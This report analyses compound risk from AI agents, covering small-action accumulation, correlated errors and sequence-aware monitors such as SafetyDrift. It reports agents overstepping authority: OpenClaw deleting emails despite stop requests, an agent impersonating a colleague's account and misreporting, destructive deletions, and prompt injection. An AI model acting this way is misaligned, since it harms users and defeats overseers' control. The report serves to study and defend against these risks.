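# Compound risk from many small AI agent actions, and oversight that tightens as exposure accumulates

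## How AI agents act and how single actions are approved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order stock and pay out money. Most safeguards check one action at a time, for instance whether the agent has permission to use a tool or whether a payment is small enough to go through without a person's approval. Compound risk is the risk of a whole set of actions. It may be far larger than the risk of any one of them, so a series of actions can do serious harm even if every action passed its check.

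Suppose a retailer's agent handles refund requests. The agent may pay up to $100 without approval, and anything larger goes to an employee. In one day it makes 400 refunds of $90. The payment software compares each one with the $100 limit and releases the money, so $36,000 leaves the company without any employee review. A single refund of $101 would have gone to an employee, though it is less than 0.3% of that total.

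The $36,000 is the retailer's aggregate exposure, the total loss that could result from everything the agent has done so far within a stated scope and period. Here the scope is one agent's refunds and the period is a day. The actual loss may be much smaller. If all 400 customers returned faulty goods, the retailer owed them the refunds and has lost nothing by paying. If a tenth of the claims were false, it has lost $3,600. If one fraudster found a wording that gets a refund every time and submitted it under 400 names, it has lost the full $36,000. The approval rule gives the same result in all three cases because it considers only the size of each payment.

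### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. "Plans" here means producing text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

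A language model only produces output, such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and returns the results to the model as input. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular services, such as files, web pages, a memory store or a payment system. A tool call is a single action taken through this software, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Developers can build approval checkpoints into the harness that pause the agent until a person approves its next action.

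The refund agent might handle a complaint with three tool calls, of which only the last moves money. The model receives the customer's complaint and outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result, a $90 kettle delivered on Tuesday, to the model's input. The model then requests the returns policy and, once that is in its input too, requests the payment. If another customer left out the order number, the agent would have to search by name, or write back and wait for a reply, before requesting the payment.

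An AI agent's model chooses each action as it goes, rather than following a sequence written beforehand. Each choice depends on what the earlier calls returned and partly on chance. Conventional workflow software calls the same services in the same order every time, so a company can inspect that order before switching the software on. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call an agent's sequence of actions the execution path, and note that the same agent may follow different paths on the same task. They have seen some paths with a handful of steps and others with thousands. Because there is no single behaviour to verify, testing before deployment can only sample what an agent does.

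Some agents can also write and run code, which lets them make new tools during a task. An agent with a supervised email tool, for example, could write a small program that sends email without using that tool. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, class this as an emerging concern because most agents that companies were running at the time could not execute code without constraint.

An agent's sequence of actions also depends on what other people do. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or never answer, and the agent has to handle whichever happens.

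### Checks on one action at a time

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use. An administrator gives the agent an account with limited rights or a list of allowed tools, and any call outside those limits fails. An agent without an email tool cannot send email, whatever the model outputs. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as genuine enforcement, unlike written instructions to the model. A rule against emailing customer data, for example, makes that action less likely but cannot stop it if the model requests it anyway.

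Content filters examine the content of a single call. They can detect a social security number in an outgoing email or hate speech in a reply to a customer. Developers often build similar checks into the agent itself, such as a step in which the model criticises its own draft. These checks run inside the agent's process, so an agent that can write code could in principle write code to bypass them.

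The organisation sets a per-action threshold, a limit that applies to each action on its own, and the system blocks any action above it or holds it until a person approves it. The limit can be a sum of money, as with the refunds, or it can cover a whole category of action, as in Prakash's example, where every purchase waits for the manager. People have little time to review what agents do, and a threshold reserves it for the actions where one mistake would do the most harm.

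None of these checks requires information about the agent's earlier actions, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent has permission to read a company database and to send email. It reads confidential records, then writes to someone outside the company. Each action is ordinary, but together they may leak confidential information. As Kaptein and colleagues put it, "No inspection of either step alone reveals the violation." Most implementations of access control cannot distinguish a harmless use of the two permissions from a harmful one. The filter can catch a social security number in the email, but it has no record that the agent had just read about a confidential deal.

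Human approval is a partial exception. Kaptein and colleagues say that a reviewer who sees the agent's whole history can exercise judgement that no fixed rule reproduces, but they have doubts about the conditions under which people actually review. Many agents together produce more requests than anyone can read carefully, and a reviewer given a long request under time pressure may simply click yes. The damage may also occur before the agent requests approval. An attacker could even steer an agent through innocent-looking steps until approval seems natural. In the refund example, the problem is more basic because the agent never requests approval.

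The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Its account of what a check misses when its only input is the current action follows from logic and is hard to dispute, but the paper does not measure how often real losses get past checks for this reason. It also limits its criticism with the words "in most implementations". The criticism would not apply to an access system that stored earlier calls and consulted them before allowing the next one, because that system would no longer be judging each action alone.

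### Large single actions and errors that spread

Compound risk is easy to confuse with two more familiar dangers. One is a single large, dangerous action. A $36,000 transfer would expose the retailer to the same loss as the 400 refunds, but the $100 threshold would stop it. Per-action safeguards work well against this danger if the limit is sensible and the reviewer pays attention.

The other is an error in one step that spoils the steps after it. Reid and colleagues observe that in long-range planning, where nobody has a correct answer to check the plan against, early errors "compound over every subsequent step". Readers could confuse this use of "compound" with compound risk. For example, the stock-ordering agent might misread a price per box as a price per piece, then pick the wrong supplier, order the wrong quantity and book warehouse space to match. The harm spreads over many steps but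 starts in one, and an inspector who looked closely at the misread quote would find the error. Correcting that step in time can put the later ones right.

In the refund case, there may be no single payment to blame. Each payment can be within the agent's authority and consistent with the returns policy as written, so an inspector who reviewed them one by one could pass them all. Removing any one payment would still leave $35,910 paid out. A generous policy and a busy day are enough to produce this total, even if the agent works properly and pursues no goal of its own.

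A spreading error and a large total can also occur together. If the agent misreads the returns policy at nine in the morning and applies the misreading until evening, the error spreads and the wrong refunds add up to a large total. The total still doesn't trigger the threshold, because each wrong refund is for $90.

### How long agents run in late 2026

Agents now take many actions before anyone reviews their work, so checking each action separately can miss a large total. That would hardly matter if agents stopped after a few actions, since three refunds of $90 come to only $270.

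The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with a suite that includes much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Using figures from the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly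 every 3.6 months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Failed tasks also add to aggregate exposure, because the agent has still made tool calls while attempting them.

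A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR cautions against reading it as the time an agent spends working alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Measurements of unattended work give much shorter times, though the available data is almost a year old. The Decoder, reporting Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, put the median stretch without human intervention at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

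Repetition does not count as length in METR's scheme either. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is, by its definition, a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but it means the refund agent's day counts only as a task of a few minutes, even though the agent does it 400 times. Large total exposure can therefore build up from work that models mastered long ago. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms in mid-2026, found that some organisations were giving their customer-facing agents tightly limited, high-volume jobs, such as processing submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Such limits restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but not the number.

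The total also outlasts any one session, meaning one continuous run of an agent, after which its working memory and often its counters reset. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) instead uses "run" for a stretch of work and "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls in which it takes place. The agents it describes are inactive most of the time. An event or a timer wakes them, they do a piece of work, save some information about it and go back to sleep, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. Sessions can also overlap. OpenAI reports that its researchers often have several running at once.

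In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a home setup in which a computer starts a new Claude Code session five times a day. Each session works through eight code repositories, fixing failed tests and building features he requested the night before. Holloran reviews and merges the proposed changes himself. Over five months this comes to roughly 750 sessions, and a counter kept inside the session would have reset to zero at the start of each one.

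## Four ways small actions add up to a large risk

Small actions can add up to a large risk in four ways. Losses can accumulate, as in the refund example. Each action can carry a small chance of a serious failure, and those chances add up over many actions. Harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. And many actions can go wrong together because they share a cause. A control that works for one of these risks may do nothing about another. For example, a daily cap on refunds will not stop an agent from emailing a confidential file.

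### Losses add

Suppose the retailer from the refund example runs a second agent, which sends a $15 voucher to any customer whose parcel is late. On the day of the 400 refunds, it sends 300 vouchers. The refunds come to $36,000 and the vouchers to $4,500, so the two agents have paid out $40,500 with no action above $100.

Average losses add in the same way. If 3% of refund claims are false, a $90 refund loses $2.70 on average, and 400 of them lose $1,080 on average. The average total is the same whether the false claims come from unrelated people or one fraudster, because averages add even when the events are connected.

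The harm can grow faster than the total spent. If the retailer has $50,000 in the bank and owes $20,000 in wages that evening, the first $30,000 of payments costs it only money, but the remaining $10,500 also leaves it unable to pay its staff in full.

The natural control is a running total with a limit. Under a limit of $10,000 a day, the refund agent could make 111 refunds of $90, and the 112th would go to an employee for review. Nobody has to estimate a probability or know which refunds are wrong to use this limit. But every action needs a dollar value, which is easy to assign to payments and hard to assign to emails or deleted files.

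### Chances add

Most of a coding agent's actions cost almost nothing unless something goes badly wrong. Suppose each step has a small probability p of a serious failure, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The probability of getting through one step safely is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others, the probability of getting through n steps safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

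1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 steps, the risk of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps under 1%, p has to be about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A rate that low is hard to establish by testing, because it would take about 300,000 trial steps without a failure to support it at the usual 95% confidence level.

For short runs, multiplying n by p gives nearly the same answer, 10% instead of 9.5% for the 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it gives 100%, which is too high because it counts a run with two failures twice. But the true risk can never be higher than this sum, even if the steps are not independent. An organisation that wants to keep a project's risk to 1% can therefore divide that 1% among the steps. It might allow 0.2% for moving a database and 0.01% for each of 80 routine edits, and require a person's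 approval for anything more. A fixed total like this is called a risk budget, and it is the control that suits added chances, though it is only as reliable as the estimates of p.

A reviewer who looks at one step at a time has no reason to object to a 0.1% risk. The other ways to reduce the total risk are to take fewer steps or make each one safer.

### Actions combine

When an agent reads confidential records and then emails an outsider, as in the earlier example, each action is harmless alone, but together they can leak the records. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step is routine, but the last one exposes confidential data because of the two before it.

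A safety tool that adds up risk scores for each step can miss this leak or stop harmless runs, depending on where its limit is set. Suppose a private read and an outside email score 4 points each, and the tool stops any run that exceeds 10. The leak scores 8 and gets through. Lowering the limit to 7 stops the leak, but it also stops an agent that reads two private records and sends nothing.

No other choice of points solves the problem. If the tool allows two reads, a read can be worth at most half the limit, and the same is true of emails. The tool must then also allow one read and one email. The total is also the same in either order, even though an email sent before the agent has read anything confidential cannot leak it.

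The number of ways actions can combine grows much faster than the number of actions. An agent that reads 30 confidential records and then sends 20 outside emails has taken 50 actions, but any of the 30 records could be in any of the 20 emails, which makes 600 possible leaks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The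 paper concludes that "The damage comes from how the steps connect". This is a weaker example than the leak, because renaming the account was outside the agent's task and a stricter permission would have blocked it.

No one knows how often harmless steps combine into real harm. The closest figure is for failed tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In about 43% of the runs that failed, it found no single step where the run went wrong. A gradual failure is not necessarily a case of harmless steps adding up to harm, but the figure suggests that reviewers who look for one bad step will often not find one.

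When risk comes from a combination of actions, the system needs a rule about sequences. For example, once an agent has read a confidential record, the system could hold all its outside emails for a person to check until the task ends. The system has to track what the agent has read to apply this rule, and it will also hold some legitimate emails, such as a report to the company's auditor. More elaborate methods, such as SafetyDrift, use the run so far to estimate how likely a later violation is.

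### Actions share a cause

Suppose a company has 50 agents that each prepare one tax return a day, with a 1% chance of a serious error on each return. These errors may not be independent, because the agents may all run the same model and follow the same instructions. In the extreme case, all 50 agents err together on 1% of days and none errs on the rest.

| On a given day | Independent errors | Errors always together |
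|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one error | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more errors | about 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 err | practically zero | 1% |

If an error costs $10,000, the average loss is $5,000 a day whether the agents err independently or together. If they err independently, they practically never make more than ten errors in one day, so a company with $100,000 in reserve can cover almost any single day's losses. If they err together, one bad day costs $500,000 and may bankrupt the company.

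A good record gives little warning of this risk, because agents that always err together have a 74% chance of going a whole month without an error. If the agents err independently, a clean month is almost impossible, so the company soon learns that they make mistakes.

Real agents are likely to fall between the two extremes, and even a weak connection makes a difference. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the number of errors, a standard measure of how far it swings around its average, is then:

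np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

For 50 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance 5.9 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

There is little data on how often deployed agents err together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a related result that Nguyen and Fithian obtained from METR's tests, in which a model attempts the same task several times. In 83% of these sets of attempts, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. The task itself is probably the shared cause, since a model will keep failing a task that is too hard for it. Similarly, if a company gives 50 copies of one model similar work, an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

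A separate limit for each agent does not help much here, because with a limit of $10,000 each, the 50 agents can still lose $500,000 in a day. The company needs a combined limit for all agents that share a model, instructions or data. It can also try a new model or new instructions on a few agents first, and stop the whole group when several fail at once. Checking the returns with another copy of the same model may add little, since that copy could make the same mistake.

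### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The 9.5% and 63% figures for added chances hold only if the failure rate stays the same throughout the run, one failure does not make another more likely, and the agent cannot repair a failure afterwards. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conditions to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to half. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The paper offers the calculation only as an illustration, and its experiments show that models depart from it.

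Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on 170 tasks fitted fairly well with a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. On this account each agent has a half-life, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Its 80% time horizon, the longest task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% time horizon, and its 99% time horizon about a seventieth. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, so it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

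*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. METR had too little data to measure the 95% horizon with confidence.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had seen METR's data fitted with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. A falling rate means more failures come early, so short tasks are riskier than the half-life suggests. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is more than 1,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with 70 times shorter under a constant rate.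 Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because another curve that fits the data about as well makes them 20 times longer.

The falling rate also has a simpler explanation, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 1% failure rate per step and the other half a constant 10%. The average failure rate on the first step is 5.5%. By step 21, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is 2.2%, although no agent has become more reliable. Zhao proves that success curves of the usual shapes cannot even rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. These explanations are hard to tell apart because METR tests each task at only one length.

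Zhao therefore gave a model, Qwen3-8B, the same work at two lengths. Each task was a chain of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version began with the same 24 and went on to 48. The model tried both versions of 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones, so it failed on the same steps about twice as often when they were part of a longer task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger gap on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

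Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the models the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting long jobs into short ones could therefore help if a person or program checks the result at each handover. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be quite different in size for a working agent.

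A model's own mistakes can also raise its failure rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then sent one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. The largest models were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history had no errors, but they also did worse after planted errors. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, whose accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

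Reasoning may have removed this particular effect, but more recent agents still make errors in clusters. Rahman and colleagues had labels for every step of their software and computer-use runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may only reflect hard stretches of a task, where an agent would make several errors in a row even if none caused the next. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their models by planting errors, though on a much simpler task.

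At the same average error rate, more runs are flawless when errors cluster than when they are independent. If the chance of an error at each step depended only on the step before, the software figures would give an average error rate of 4.8%. Over 28 steps, the average length of those runs, independent errors at that rate would cause at least one error in 75% of runs. Clustered errors would affect only 58%, because more of them fall in the same runs. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, as it was for the 50 tax agents.

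So clustering alone cannot explain why some models do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports one such model, Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks four times as long, it completed 22.2%, while the formula predicts 33.0%. But the average for all ten models in the paper fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34%. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence about current agents because the study used artificial tasks and older models such as GPT-4o mini. Together, these results do not support any one rule for how failure rates change over a task.

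Whether an agent can repair a failure depends on what went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still completed 72% of tasks after a first mistake, largely because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Computer-use agents, which get less feedback, completed only 19% of tasks after a first mistake. Some mistakes are also permanent. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions the researchers identified, 75% were irreversible.

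The formula gives a reasonable first estimate of the risk of irreversible harm, because its condition that nothing can be repaired is realistic in that case. The value of p should come from runs as long as the real ones, because Zhao's experiment suggests that short tests could underestimate it.

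## Sequences that escalate without any step crossing a limit

In incremental escalation, each action has larger consequences than the last, but none crosses the per-action threshold. The 400 refunds did not escalate, because each payment mattered as much as the one before.

Suppose a shop lets a pricing agent cut any price by up to 5% without approval, and asks it to clear slow-selling stock. The agent cuts the price of a $100 lamp by 5%, sees few sales and cuts it again. After six cuts the lamp sells for $73.51. If the shop paid $70 for it, the seventh cut, to $69.83, makes every sale a loss, and after ten cuts the shop loses about $10 on each lamp. The software allows every cut because it compares each new price only with the previous one. If it compared each price with the original $100, it would block the second cut.

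Consequences can also grow because actions combine, as in the earlier leak of confidential records. This growth is harder to measure because no figure rises.

### Three causes

An agent can escalate while it pursues an ordinary task, as the pricing agent does. Each step is a reasonable response to the result of the previous one, but nobody wants the outcome. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file, and emails the team the raw customer data along with the summary.

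An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes as "machines social engineering other machines." The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may then follow them as if they came from the user.

Which safeguards can work depends on why the sequence escalates. When an agent drifts during ordinary work, asking the user will often correct the problem, because the user does not want the result either. When the cause is planted instructions, restricting what the agent may do after reading outside material also helps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that a person can also deliberately divide a harmful task into requests that each look reasonable. Asking that person for approval would not prevent the harm.

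### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026, an agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, while she was telling it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and can manage email and calendars. Her post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to the Fortune article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

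Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take as input at once. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, OpenClaw handles this by compressing older parts of a session into a summary (compaction). The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent carried on without it.

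Willison (2026), a software developer, posted Yue's screenshot on his blog. The agent's commands range from a search for 20 emails at a time to one that would trash everything older than 15 February except what was on a keep list. A comment in the commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was happening, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended its processes. Other users told her that OpenClaw is programmed to halt at a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her messages all contained other words.

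The incident shows that many small actions can add up to damage before a person can intervene. Deleting one old email matters little, and the agent's access to the account allowed it. But this is not a pure case of incremental escalation, because Yue had told the agent not to delete anything without approval, and its first deletion crossed that limit. Her limit was only text in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. A count of deletions kept outside the model would have survived compaction, and a pause after the first 20 would have left most of the inbox untouched.

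The cause and scale are somewhat uncertain. The account comes from Yue herself, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as a report. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's settings files and thought she might have missed one. Ahmed quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's message to Yue mentions hundreds of emails. Users can usually recover trashed and archived email, so the lasting loss may have been small.

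Earlier that month, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported a similar incident. A software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. This case is closer to the refund example because the harm came from the number of messages.

### How often agents exceed their authority

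Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina tested how often agents take actions the user has not authorised (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026). They built 286 tasks, each with a list of unauthorised actions, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorisation. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account.

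They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of them, the agent took at least one action on the list. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference to the rate overall.

The study also compared two of the causes of escalation, using 87 pairs of similar tasks. One task in each pair contained a planted instruction, and the other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or an approved method that took longer than a shortcut. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with planted instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, so a company that defends its agents only against attackers may miss the more common problem. Another ordinary pressure is having so much material to process that the model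 loses an early detail of its instructions, much as happened with Yue's inbox.

But the 19.2% measures oversteps, not accumulation. A run counts once whether the agent took one unauthorised action or ten, and whether the consequences were serious or trivial. An agent can also escalate without overstepping, as the pricing agent did with cuts it was authorised to make. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues warn that failures that develop over days or repeated sessions may not appear.

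The 19.2% figure is not the rate to expect in everyday use, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already overstepped, and the test environment, by design, did not block any unauthorised action. However, the count leaves out any overstep that was not on a task's list.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user always answered and refused anything on the list. A real person might be away, or might be swayed by how the agent words its request.

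### How SafetyDrift works

SafetyDrift, which Dhodapkar and Pishori published in March 2026, tries to predict a violation from the whole run so far. It describes the agent's position by three properties, which together make up its state:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Data exposure: the most sensitive data the agent has read | none, public, internal, sensitive, credentials |
| Tool power: the most powerful kind of tool it has used | read only, write files, run code, use the network |
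| Reversibility: whether its actions can be undone | fully, partly, not at all |

Data exposure and tool power can rise but not fall during a run, because an agent cannot undo reading a password. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations of the three properties to a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

In the customer feedback example, the agent's risk level is "safe" while it searches internal records. When it reads emails with personal details, its data exposure rises to "sensitive" and its risk level to "mild". Saving the details to a file doesn't change the risk level. Sending an email raises it to "violated", because the action uses the network, is irreversible, and comes after the agent has read sensitive data.

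To estimate how agents move between these levels, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran the model Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, most of them many times. This gave 357 runs with an average of 8.3 steps. They used 285 runs for the estimates and kept 72 for testing. The table gives the chance of each level after one more step:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
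|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level, so the risk over several steps is simple to calculate. An agent at "mild" has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. It can also stay at "mild" and violate on the step after (74% × 13% = 9.6%), or move to "elevated" and violate from there (13% × 7% = 0.9%). The total risk is about 23.5% over two steps and 46.3% over five.

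The same calculation gives only 29.5% over five steps from "critical", which is supposed to be a worse level. The reason is that the table mixes different kinds of task, and most agents at "mild" were doing tasks that usually ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore estimated a separate chain for each of four categories:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
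| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps, and an agent at the "elevated" level had a 96.9% chance. The paper calls these levels points of no return, although a monitor can still stop the agent there. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5% at every level.

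The resulting monitor works out the agent's new state before each action and looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps for that type of task. If the chance is above a set threshold, it can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person. The lookup takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Of the 72 test runs, 38 contained a violation and 34 did not:

| Method | Violations caught (95% interval) | False alarms (95% interval) |
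|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (83–99%) | 11.8% (5–27%) |
| Model judging single steps | 52.6% (37–68%) | 38.2% (24–55%) |
| Model also shown the three latest actions | 57.9% (42–72%) | 47.1% (31–63%) |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% (30–60%) | 55.9% (39–71%) |

On average, SafetyDrift raised the alarm 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving the judging model some recent history increased its false alarms and hardly helped it catch more violations.

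### Problems with the SafetyDrift results

The paper also states that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the model's design, not from observation. An agent can reach "violated" from every other level but never leave it, and the model has no outcome for finishing the task. An agent at "critical" has a 7% risk of a violation on every step, so its chance of avoiding one falls to about 3% after 50 steps and keeps falling towards zero.

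Real agents stop when they finish a task, which limits their chance of ever committing a violation. If the agent at "critical" also had a 14% chance of finishing on each step, that chance would be only one in three. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the useful figure is the risk over the expected length of a task.

A more serious problem is that the labels record which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, but not what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records and emails a summary with no personal details, that still counts as a violation. Many communication tasks, such as writing to clients, require an email, so some of the 100% rate may come from agents that did their work properly. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this limitation.

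The rules can also misjudge a sequence because they ignore the order of events. Suppose an agent emails a supplier, then reads a confidential file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. It has used the network, read sensitive data and done something irreversible, so the rules put it at "violated" even though no confidential data has left the company.

These labels also favour SafetyDrift in the comparison with the judging models. SafetyDrift predicts labels that come from its own rules, whereas a judge that correctly passed a clean email would be marked as having missed a violation. Most test runs were new attempts at tasks the monitor had already learned from, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

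With only 72 test runs, the intervals are wide, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from one harmless run in 20 to more than one in four. SafetyDrift's advantage in catching violations is too large to be chance, since the low end of its interval is above the high end of every other method's.

But a much simpler rule, flagging every data handling and communication run whatever the agent did, would probably have scored exactly as well. The researchers divided the runs so that the test set had about the same mix of task types and violations as the full set. Those two categories should therefore account for 36 of the 38 violating test runs and 4 of the 34 harmless ones. The rule would then flag 94.7% of violating runs and 11.8% of harmless ones.

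This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The monitor did best with a threshold of 40% to 50%. In data handling, the risk over five steps is at least 56% from every level, so that threshold flags every run. It also flags every communication run on its way to a violation, and it never flags a technical run. A version of the monitor that also considered the agent's previous level scored exactly the same. So these results do not show that tracking an agent's steps predicts violations better than knowing its task type.

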